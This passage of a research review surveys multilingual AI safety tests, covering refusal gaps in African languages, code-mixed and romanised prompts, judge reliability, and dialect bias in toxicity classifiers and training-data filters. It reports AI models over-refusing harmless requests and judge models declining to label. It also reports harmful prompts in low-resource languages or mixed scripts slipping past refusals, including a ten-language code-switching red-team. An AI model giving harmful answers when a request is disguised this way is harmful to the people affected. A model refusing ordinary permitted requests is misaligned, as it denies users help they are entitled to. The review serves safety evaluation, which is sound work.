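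Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds on the same task, although DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained further on African languages, scored 90.6%, the highest of the open models. The 4-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher in African languages than in English, but mainly because its English score was only about 42%.

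Models were much worse at naming the type of harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best average across the ten categories, at 54%. No model scored above 17% on ethical and moral risk, which covers manipulation and deception that may be legal. That category overlaps with fraud and political manipulation, so a model could correctly identify a prompt as harmful and still choose the wrong label.

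The researchers also trained their own guard model on the dataset and a larger synthetic extension of it. With 270 million parameters, it performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size, which matters where computing power is expensive. But Grok 3 wrote both the training and test prompts, so the score may partly reflect patterns in how Grok 3 writes harmful requests. Only a test on messages from real users would settle that.

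### Guard models that read a written policy

Some newer guard models take a written policy as input instead of relying on a fixed list of harms. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models and general-purpose models apply such policies in ten African languages, again without Pidgin. For each English query they took from the Amplify Initiative collection, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules suited to the country and subject, and two other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke the rules. The model being tested had to decide whether the chatbot had followed them.

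The researchers ran the test with everything in English, with English rules and a conversation in an African language, and with both in the African language. The table gives F1 scores for six of the fifteen models.

| Model | All English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general-purpose) | 98 | 83 | 81 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
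| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Translating the policy as well as the conversation lowered the scores of eleven of the fifteen models. For most of them, though not for DynaGuard, a developer would do better to keep the policy in English, even if every user writes in Swahili.

Some of the decline may come from the translations, which were made with Google Translate. Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic quality score to filter out bad ones, and only 98 of 388 Igbo test items passed. To set the passing threshold, four native speakers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, checked 20 items apiece. The researchers applied the same threshold to the other languages without a native speaker's check.

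Another reason for Llama Guard's low scores is that it applies Meta's own categories instead of the written policy, so a reply can break a local rule without falling into any of them. CultureGuard, which has multilingual safety training, missed more violations in English than in the African languages, yet its F1 score was 20 points higher in English. Only missed violations and false alarms lower F1, so CultureGuard must have raised many more false alarms in the African languages.

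### Safety and language quality in strong and weak models

*AfriGuard* also tested ten chat models on its prompts, in the African languages and in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the replies, grading the handling of risk separately from the quality of the language. To do well on safety, a reply to a harmful prompt had to recognise the problem and decline or redirect, and a reply to a harmless prompt had to help. The table shows results for seven of the ten models, with African languages first and English second.

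| Model | Safety handling | Language quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 / 87.8 | 69.0 / 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 / 87.5 | 46.8 / 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 / 77.4 | 46.3 / 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 / 66.9 | 6.4 / 53.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 / 82.2 | 24.2 / 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 / 76.0 | 8.4 / 74.1 |

These scores are average marks, so they don't show what share of a model's replies were harmful. The judge could give 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the published scores fit a scale on which 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 100. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score of 32.2 corresponds to an average mark just under 3, which stands for a serious misjudgement of risk or little sign of safe handling.

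GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 2 points lower on safety in the African languages than in English, although its language quality fell by 13 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 44 points on safety and 66 on language quality. For the smaller models, a good English score was a poor predictor of performance in the African languages. Google's two Gemma 4 models were 5 points apart on safety in English and 22 apart in the African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same English score, but the score of AfriqueQwen, which had extra training on African languages, fell far less.

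The safety score depends partly on language quality, because the judge was instructed to count an incoherent reply as unsafe even if it contained nothing harmful. This keeps poor comprehension from looking like safety, as it did for Qwen3 32B in Yoruba, but it also means that part of Llama's 44-point loss comes from bad Hausa or Wolof. Language quality only partly explains the safety scores, since gpt-oss-20b wrote even worse than Llama and still scored 15 points higher on safety. It may often have refused in English, which the judge would mark down for language but not necessarily for safety.

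GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge, belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, the model it ranked first, and judge models may favour replies that resemble their own. The researchers chose it because other candidates failed to return a judgement too often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed on 71% of the unsafe prompts in African languages and 63% of those in English. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 36% and 5%, so it refused to judge about seven times as often in African languages, whereas chatbots usually refuse more often in English. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.1% in both.

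Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels. They saw each label before accepting or rejecting it, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch. Nobody checked the other seven languages this way. The 2-point difference for GPT-5.6 Luna is therefore too small to trust, but bias in the judge is unlikely to explain Llama's 44-point difference.

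### Training on the paired prompts

Fine-tuning on the *AfriGuard* data improved small models considerably. The researchers trained each model once on about 46,000 prompts paired with suitable answers, in two formats. In the plain format, the model learned to give the answer directly. In the structured format, it first stated whether the prompt was safe and named its category.

| Model | Safety handling before | After plain training | After structured training |
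|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.5 / 70.5 | 73.9 / 83.0 | 38.5 / 65.0 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 50.3 / 78.4 | 68.7 / 84.4 | 66.4 / 84.5 |

For the African languages, plain training roughly halved both models' distance to English and turned many incoherent replies into proper refusals. The structured format did almost as well for Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model from Cohere, but it made AfriqueQwen3.5 4B worse in every respect the judge scored. Even plain training lowered AfriqueQwen's score for cultural understanding from 58 to 48. The model may have picked up Grok 3's generic way of answering along with its refusals. All these scores come from one training run per setting, judged on prompts from the same source as the training data.

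The third product of the dataset is a refusal detector, a small classifier that takes a prompt and a reply and predicts whether the reply is a refusal. Its F1 score was above 90 in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector stayed below 70. But every unsafe prompt in the training data is paired with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer, so a detector could score well by using only the prompt. The test data has the same pairing and would not reveal this. Such a detector would count harmful answers as refusals and miss refusals of harmless prompts. Testing the detector on harmful prompts with harmful answers and harmless prompts with refusals would show whether it ignores the reply.

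### What replaces the missing refusals

For *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on harmful prompts and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each reply was a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection (much like a non-answer). The averages below are for prompts sent as plain requests in English, Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba.

| | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
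|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.1% | 15.8% | 6.1% |
| Six African languages | 62.7% | 17.2% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell by 15 points, while deflections rose by 14 and harmful answers by 1. The same replies therefore show a large loss of safety or almost none, depending on whether one counts only refusals or only harmful answers.

Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's harmful-answer rate more than doubled, from 14% to 33%. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model from the same company, refused about 80% of the prompts in both cases, and its harmful-answer rate fell from 11% to 8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9% of the African-language prompts, compared with 24% for its older GPT-4o.

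A model can deflect a prompt it understands. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 44% of the prompts in the African languages, but it also deflected 22% in English, which it plainly understands. Some of these deflections were probably cautious partial answers.

The judge was also unreliable in several languages. Three native speakers per language labelled five models' replies to 50 of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 matched their majority vote 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic and 58% in Igbo. Newer judge models did little better overall. The replies also looked much less safe to the native speakers, who labelled 35% of them as refusals and 33% as harmful. For the same five models on the full set of prompts, the judge had found about 66% refusals and 18% harmful answers. The sample may contain harder prompts, but the judge may also have missed harm, so the 1-point rise in harmful answers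 is much less certain than the rise in deflections.

The languages rank differently on each measure in the human labels. Each row covers 250 replies, and the last column excludes deflected replies.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62% | 29% | 9% | 32% |
| Hausa | 43% | 48% | 10% | 53% |
| Chichewa | 36% | 42% | 22% | 53% |
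| Yoruba | 27% | 34% | 39% | 56% |
| Igbo | 27% | 22% | 51% | 45% |
| Amharic | 15% | 22% | 63% | 59% |

Models gave harmful answers least often in Amharic and Igbo, but they refused far more often in Swahili. When models engaged with an Amharic prompt, they gave harmful answers more often than they refused. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the Amharic script is part of the problem, because models split it into many more pieces than text in the Latin alphabet. The test included only one such script, so they could not separate its effect from that of the language.

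They also compared direct translations of a Western test set with versions adapted to African places and institutions, and concluded that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable. With the adapted prompts, GPT-4o's harmful-answer rate rose from 15% to 28% in the seven African languages (the six above and isiXhosa), but it also rose from 3% to 23% in English, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 5. For GPT-4o at least, most of the effect is therefore not specific to African languages. The adapted prompts were richer and not exact equivalents, which may have made them harder to recognise as harmful in any language.

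Another part of the test measured over-refusal with 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for ways to get an edge in online exams. On average, eight models refused 48% of these prompts and deflected 13% in English, compared with 40% and 28% in the six African languages. African-language speakers therefore met slightly fewer refusals but got less help overall, because many more replies didn't address the question. The native speakers checked only replies to harmful prompts, so the judge may have counted some cautious but useful answers as refusals here.

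Adding English to the prompts restored many of the refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave fewer harmful and fewer deflected replies when the same requests mixed English with an African language.

### When a test counts only refusals

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reported a steeper decline than any of these averages. Faruna sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful prompts per language and recorded whether it refused. The refusal rate was about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with roughly two million speakers. To compare languages, Faruna proposed a measure called refusal centroid drift, the share of a model's English refusals that it loses in language L:

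RCD(L) = 1 − (refusal rate in L ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, the formula gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. Faruna's results table instead lists 0.55, the difference between 90% and 35%, and also uses simple differences for the other languages. "Centroid" refers to the centre of a cluster of activity inside a model, but the measure uses only refusal rates.

Faruna's English prompts were blunt requests, while many of those in the other languages used a frame such as folklore, history or fiction, so language and framing changed together. Faruna writes that Gemini also refused most framed prompts in English, but gives no separate rate for them. The classifier searched for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counted any reply under 20 words as a likely refusal. It would therefore have counted a refusal written in Hausa as compliance if it was 20 words or more. Five refusals in 14 prompts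 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages could be due to chance.

Most importantly, Faruna counts every reply that is not a refusal as compliance. Gemini 2.0 Flash, slightly older than the Gemini 2.5 Flash that Faruna tested, had the same refusal rate in Yoruba but gave harmful answers to only 6% of Anyanwu and colleagues' prompts. Faruna does document four harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the refusal rates do not show how common such answers are.

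*The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes* (2026), a pilot study, found that Llama 3 8B refused all 15 harmful prompts in English and none of the 15 in Somali. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) followed this up by testing four small open models, and added a label for unclear replies, such as incoherent ones or ones in the wrong language. Each model received 100 prompts in each language, so the counts below are also percentages.

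| Model | English: refused / harmful / unclear | Somali: refused / harmful / unclear | Fall in refusals | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 12 / 81 | 93 | +12 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 / 17 / 0 | 5 / 4 / 91 | 78 | −13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 / 4 / 0 | 25 / 4 / 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 10 / 30 | 40 | +10 |

Across the four models, refusals fell from 379 to 97, while harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. Dahir read the 30 harmful Somali answers and found that just 9 were coherent Somali. All 9 came from Gemma, which refused most often in Somali but could do more harm than the other models because it could write the language.

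The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also affected these numbers. Its safety training led it to decline to label 34 of the 800 replies, so Dahir labelled those by hand and found 14 refusals among them. An older public results page, Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench*, shows slightly lower refusal rates, and the differences also add up to 14 refusals. The older page apparently counted a reply as "not refused" whenever the judge had declined to label it.

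To see how well the models handled Somali, Dahir gave them 50 harmless prompts. Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or less. Aya refused 34% of the harmless prompts, although it had refused only 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets of prompts differ, and a single person labelled the harmless set, but a model that refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones is probably not responding to harm.

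## Prompts that mix languages

Many speakers of Hindi, Tagalog, Arabic or Hausa also know English and often use both languages in one message, so a safety system has to recognise harmful requests that are only partly in English. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models gave harmful answers more often when a prompt mixed languages, others did so less often, and some mostly produced non-answers. Writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script seems to cause more trouble than mixing does. Machines or researchers produced nearly all the test prompts, so there is very little evidence about the messages bilingual people actually send.

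### How bilingual people mix languages

When two languages are mixed, one usually supplies the grammar and the other some of the words. Linguists call the first the matrix language and the second the embedded language. In the Hinglish (Hindi-English) sentence "Phone ko charge karo" ("Charge the phone"), from *CMLFormer* (2025), the matrix language is Hindi. *Ko* marks the object, and *karo* ("do") turns the English word *charge* into a Hindi verb. The sentence changes language three times in four words. In the mixed Tamil-English utterances that *EnTaCs* (2026) analysed, an average of 62.8% of the words were Tamil and 30.2% were English.

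People also switch between clauses, as in "Kal exam hai, so I can't come" ("There's an exam tomorrow, so I can't come"). Each half follows the grammar of its own language. Mixing can also happen within a word, as in Tagalog *nag-drive* ("drove"), which adds a Tagalog prefix to an English verb. The line between a switch and a loanword is blurry, since even a Hindi speaker who knows no English says *phone*. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) found that in Kazakh-Russian text, where annotators drew this line mattered more for identifying switches than the choice of model.

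Spelling adds a further difficulty. Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many people type it in Latin letters, with no standard spelling, so *kar* may also appear as *kr*, and *shukriya* ("thank you") as *shukria*. Arabizi similarly writes Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for some sounds. Romanised spelling often occurs with language mixing but is separate from it. A message can be entirely in Hindi but typed in Latin letters, and a mixed message can keep each language in its own script.

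### How a tokenizer splits a mixed sentence

Before a model processes a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns what each piece tends to mean in context. In "Mujhe email likhna hai" ("I have to write an email"), *email* probably stays whole because it is common in English. *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026) shows that the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older Google model that many classifiers build on, cuts *likhna* ("to write") into *li*, *kh* and *na*. The word consists of the stem *likh* ("write") and the ending *na*, so the first cut splits the stem.

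A model that has seen enough romanised Hindi can learn that *likhna* means "to write", even when the word is split into the pieces *li-kh-na*. But a different spelling of a word often splits into a different sequence of pieces, which the model has to learn separately.

The number of pieces a tokenizer splits the text into is less of a problem. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran nine tokenizers on 13,732 Hinglish social media posts and their English translations. GPT-4o's tokenizer used 1.61 pieces per word for the Hinglish posts and 1.36 for the English. The Hinglish posts also had 8% more words, so they took 28% more pieces overall. Formal Hindi in Devanagari took 57% more pieces than English, and Odia, another Indian language, took five times as many. Hinglish needs fewer pieces than either because the tokenizer can reuse pieces it learned from English.

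That reuse can also mislead a model. In "Woh ghar par the" ("They were at home"), *the* is Hindi for "were", but a tokenizer can give it the same piece as the English article. If a developer trains a classifier on English examples and separate Hindi examples in Devanagari, it learns this piece only as an English word and learns the Hindi verb from entirely different pieces. *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well models sort messages by topic, gives this as a plausible reason why romanised Hindi and Arabic are hard for them.

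Programs that identify languages make related mistakes. *EnTaCs* trained a model to label each word in romanised text as Tamil or English. The model did worse when its training data also included text in Tamil script, probably because it learned to treat the script as the only sign of Tamil. In *Loanword or Switch?*, a language identification program mistook short Kazakh phrases for Kyrgyz or Ukrainian, and informal spelling made this worse. The program recognised one such phrase as Kazakh after the researchers restored the standard spelling.

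Such errors matter for a guard model like the one in *X-Guard* (2025), which detects the language of a message, translates it into English and then judges whether it is safe. If the model misidentifies the language, the translation may also be wrong. *X-Guard* does route mixed text separately, but it classes such text as a style of attack, although many users ordinarily write this way.

### Confused answers from Tiny Aya

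In 2026, a volunteer team tested how Tiny Aya Global handles harmful prompts that mix languages. Cohere designed the Tiny Aya models for communities to adapt to their own needs. The team's leader describes the project in a Cohere Labs blog post, *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*.

The team generated prompts from recent news so that the model was less likely to have seen similar ones during training. The prompts covered seven categories of harm, including hate speech, violent crime, privacy abuse and fraud that uses AI. Each prompt mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, and native or near-native speakers checked the results. Versions with Chinese and Indonesian were still in progress.

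The team found that many replies didn't fit the usual categories of harmful and not harmful. The model answered in the wrong language, translated the prompt instead of responding to it, or wrote something incoherent. The team therefore gave its judge model a third category, "confused", which is close to what this report calls a non-answer. The table shows approximate results for the model before the team trained it further.

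| Reply | Share of replies | In a safe-or-unsafe count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 66% | Safe |
| Confused | 30% | Safe |
| Harmful | 4% | Unsafe |

A safe-or-unsafe count would have scored the model 96% safe, because it groups the confused replies with the refusals. The team does not claim that the confused replies were dangerous, but it expects them to turn into either refusals or harmful answers as models get better at reading mixed text, and it cannot predict which. If all of them became refusals, the harmful-answer rate would stay at 4%, and if all became harmful answers, it would rise to 34%. If they split in the same proportion as the clear replies, it would be about 6%.

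The post gives no results for the same prompts in plain English, Hindi or Romanian, so it does not show that mixing languages caused the confusion. A small model might show the same confusion with Romanian alone. The team attributes the confusion to the model's multilingual architecture because the confusion appeared before fine-tuning, but gaps in the original training data or awkward prompts could also explain it. The post also does not report sample sizes, separate results for the two language pairs or any check of the judge's accuracy.

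"Wrong language" is also harder to define when the prompt contains two languages. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), a set of instructions mixing English with romanised Indian languages, three small open models replied in English instead of the mixed style more than 98% of the time. An English reply to a Hinglish question can be useful, and an English refusal is still a refusal, so a judge that put such replies in the confused category would overstate how often models are confused.

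The Tiny Aya team also found that fine-tuning on harmful data weakened the model's safety behaviour, and that the size of this effect depended heavily on the training settings.

### Prompts written to resemble everyday speech

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2025) reported 46.7% more successful attacks with queries that combined up to ten languages than with standard English queries. People do not write in ten languages at once, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary bilingual users. *MrGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, reported tests that combined English with only one other language, an approach it described as more realistic.

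*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a safety test of natural mixing. It was done for Kazakhstan, where many people switch between Kazakh and Russian in the same sentence. The team took 500 risky questions available in both languages and wrote a third version of each, mixing the two as people there do. Each number below is the count of unsafe answers to the 500 questions.

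| Model | Kazakh | Russian | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 34 | 86 |
| YandexGPT | 65 | 42 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 27 | 19 |
| Claude | 9 | 22 | 16 |

Only Llama gave more unsafe answers to mixed questions than to questions in either Kazakh or Russian alone. Its rate was about 7 percentage points higher than in Kazakh and 10 higher than in Russian, and both differences are too large to be due to chance. The rates for GPT-4o and Claude on mixed questions fell between their Kazakh and Russian rates. YandexGPT, from the Russian company Yandex, gave far fewer unsafe answers to mixed questions than to Kazakh ones. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that it may have understood mixed text poorly and given vague replies, which counted as safe. The test has no separate category for confused replies, so its results can't show whether this happened.

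GPT-4o judged all the answers. It agreed with human labels about 90% of the time in both Kazakh and Russian, but the researchers reported no separate check on replies to mixed questions. The test also has no English version of the 500 questions in this comparison, so it shows how mixing languages changes a model's behaviour but not the size of the safety gap with standard English.

A later study from Kazakhstan, *Stereotype Bias in a Bilingual Setting* (Laiyk, Orel and colleagues, 2026), examined stereotypes, the kind of harm that increased most in Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers collected 5,634 statements in Kazakh, Russian and a mix of the two, had people verify them, and measured the probability each model assigned to them. They concluded that bias was strongest in the mixed text. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) found roughly the opposite in India, where open models showed less stereotype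 bias in Hinglish than in single languages. It suggests that the models had been trained on little Hinglish, so the low score would partly reflect unfamiliarity. Neither study's measure shows what a model would write in answer to a user.

### Mixed words and romanised spelling

English words in a prompt may help a guard model that learned mainly from English. *PolyGuard* (2025) compared several guard models on an English test set, a translated version and a code-switched version. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 61 in English, 52 on the translations and 59 on the mixed text. DuoGuard scored 83, 59 and 73 on the same three sets. Similarly, adding English to prompts in African languages restored some of Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals.

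In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of mixing languages from that of spelling by putting 2,049 Bangla test prompts into three forms. The first was in Bangla script. In the second, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and left the rest in Bangla script. In the third, a model rewrote the Bangla in Latin letters without changing the words. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system labelled as safe.

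| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general-purpose models | 47 | 49 | 63 |
| IndicGuard | 30 | 32 | 63 |
| PolyGuard | 33 | 35 | 60 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57 | 60 | 52 |

Mixing languages increased the miss rate by only 2 or 3 points, while romanised spelling roughly doubled it for the two strongest guard models. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful prompts in romanised text, but it also flagged 20% of the safe romanised prompts, compared with 1% of those in Bangla script.

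The researchers then trained their own small classifier on one form at a time. After training on Bangla script alone, its average F1 score was 87 on Bangla script, 76 on mixed text and 39 on romanised text. Training on romanised text alone gave 80 on that form but only 45 on Bangla script. The classifier could apply little of what it had learned about harmful requests in one alphabet to the other, even though the words were the same. Training on all three forms brought every score above 84. Those high scores may not hold outside the test, because most of the safe prompts were product complaints built from templates, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

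The general-purpose models' own answers also changed when prompts were in romanised Bangla. Four of the six complied with harmful requests more often than in Bangla script, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The other two, Command A+ and TigerLLM, complied much less often, but they also gave fewer suitable replies to merely offensive prompts, which they should have answered. Their rates of suitable replies fell from 71% to 25% and from 76% to 33%, respectively. Poor comprehension probably explains most of their apparent improvement. All the compliance figures are uncertain because the two main judge models agreed on whether a reply complied in only 48% of cases, and a third model had to decide many of them.

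Mixing languages had a small effect in the test, but that may not hold for real messages. In one harmless example, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for", which a bilingual writer would not do. Nobody checked the mixed or romanised prompts by hand. The test also leaves out prompts that combine English words with romanised Bangla, a common way to write online.

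### Harmless messages and false alarms

A safety system can also fail bilingual users by blocking ordinary messages. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models on 210 harmful and 520 harmless prompts in Arabizi. They then trained each model further using refusals in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and tested it again. The table gives refusal rates in Arabizi before and after the training.

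| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84% → 89% | 50% → 57% |
| ALLaM 7B | 70% → 75% | 45% → 43% |
| Fanar 9B | 44% → 53% | 3% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% → 43% | 8% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23% → 35% | 15% → 20% |

Llama refused the largest share of harmful prompts, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, rarely refused harmless prompts but refused fewer than half of the harmful ones. After the extra training, all five models refused about 90% or more of harmful prompts in a separate test that was mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. None reached 90% in Arabizi, so the training carried over only partly.

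Annotators also examined 44 replies, across several forms of Arabic, that did not fully refuse harmful prompts. They judged 25 harmful and the rest partial refusals, safe redirections or confused answers. The judge model was less accurate in Arabizi, at 77.5%, than in the other forms. Annotators rated 22 of 30 Arabizi prompts as natural or mostly natural, so the prompts are better than unchecked conversions, but they are still not text from real users.

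False alarms also increased in a test of mixed Tamil-English posts. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech detector on English and tested it on 3,017 posts, each in English and in a machine-generated mixed version. The system allowed a post if the detector estimated the chance of hate at below 3.1%, flagged it if the estimate was above 80%, and sent everything in between to a human reviewer.

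The mixed version changed the decision for 26.5% of the posts. The share going to human review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%, and wrongly flagged harmless posts rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. This meant more work for reviewers and more blocked messages for people who had written nothing hateful. But the share of hateful posts that got through fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, probably because the threshold was so low that a little extra uncertainty was enough to send a post to review.

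### Gaps in the evidence

There is little safety data from natural mixed writing outside Singapore, where developers have built filters for Singlish. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found that small open models gave more harmful answers to mixed Hindi-English prompts than to English ones. In *Indi-RomCoM*, most models scored below 50% at detecting toxic content when the instructions mixed English with romanised Indian languages. Both results suggest that the gap persists, but neither is based on real messages to chatbots. The Arabizi prompts were converted from existing ones, and they test romanised spelling more than switching between Arabic and English.

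Taglish, a mix of Tagalog and English, seems to have no published safety test, although *Batayan* (2025), a benchmark for Filipino, cites research that describes Taglish as the actual common language of the Philippines. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tests guard models in Filipino with the help of native speakers, but those scores do not show how the models handle Taglish.

Newer models have also been released since most of these tests. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-4o, and the newest models whose answers Kabir and colleagues tested were small or mid-sized, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B. The results may not apply to the strongest current models.

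Researchers have collected real mixed-language text for general language tasks. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025) is a large collection of Hindi-English text with expert labels, and *EnTaCs* analysed 35,650 romanised Tamil-English utterances. A safety team could use these collections to see which words people switch and how they spell them, and then ask bilingual speakers to write test prompts in the same way.

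## African American English in filters, reward models and refusals

African American English uses the same alphabet as standard English and most of the same words, so it avoids many of the problems that mixed and romanised text cause. Researchers have still found that models treat it differently at several stages, from the filtering of training text to the finished model's replies. The evidence is strongest for older toxicity classifiers, which score the dialect as more offensive. It is weaker for reward models, where the result depends on whether people or a program wrote the dialect text. In 2026, Haq and Saldías claimed that writing in the dialect gets users past a model's refusals, but their counts do not support this.

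### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier scores how offensive a text is. Developers use them to moderate posts and clean training data, and guard models do a similar job for chatbots. The classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that texts with markers of African American English tended to have higher toxicity ratings in several widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect or if its author identified as African American.

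Sap and colleagues traced the bias to annotators who were insensitive to differences in dialect. An annotator who doesn't know African American English may take a friendly remark for an insult, and a classifier trained on that label will score similar remarks as insults. They proposed making annotators aware of a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Also in 2019, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic bias against the dialect with all five.

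In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a freely available classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English.

| Average score | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The average toxicity score was almost twice as high for tweets in African American English, and their average identity hate score was almost nine times as high, although both identity hate averages were low. Half of these tweets had a toxicity score of about 0.05 or less, so a minority with high scores pulled up the average.

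Ghimire found that the classifier flagged more of the dialect tweets at every threshold except the two extremes, so a moderator could not have removed the difference by choosing another threshold.

The two sets of tweets also differ in content. Ghimire treated all 20,000 as harmless, so flagging a tweet with a real insult counts as a false alarm, and the gap reflects content as well as dialect. Matched sentences that differ only in dialect would isolate its effect. The study's teaching tool includes some, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", but the benchmark did not use them. Toxic-bert's developers also recommend a newer classifier, which Ghimire did not test.

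*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in guard models and filters for training text, which both flag too many texts that mention certain groups, including transgender people, women and Central Americans. People would have kept 88.5% of the content that a filter flagged and 91.3% of the content that a guard model flagged. These results concern the groups a text mentions, so they do not show whether today's guard models still over-flag African American English.

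### Filters for training text

Pretraining filters determine which web pages a model learns from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of mostly English training text for African American English, which they call African American Language. Using a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets, they found the dialect in as few as 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and as many as 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is much less filtered. In FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection of educational pages that they used as a baseline, the share was 0.0009%.

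One of the collections, C4, shows the effect of a single filter because versions exist with and without it. The filter removes every page that contains a word from a blocklist. The last column is calculated from the document counts that Deas and colleagues report.

| | Without blocklist | With blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents classified as African American English | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

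The blocklist removed documents classified as African American English almost five times as often as documents in general. Leaving out *is* or *are*, as in "he running", was the dialect's most common grammatical feature before filtering, but it was far less common in the documents that remained.

These figures depend on a classifier that often made mistakes. Three native speakers trained in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it had given more than 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier also selected a text in Hawaiian Creole, and one of the song lyrics in the sample ("You go dey hear") looks like Nigerian Pidgin, with *go* marking the future. The true share of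 African American English could therefore be even lower, unless the classifier also missed many texts.

The same weakness affects a test of 16 automatic filters. Deas and colleagues ran them on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove pages classified as African American English than pages classified as standard English. They used only pages whose classification had a probability of at least 80%, but in C4 the native speakers found dialect features in fewer than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the pages the filters removed were lists of keywords, which a good filter should remove. Some of the 37% that the C4 blocklist removed may also have been keyword lists.

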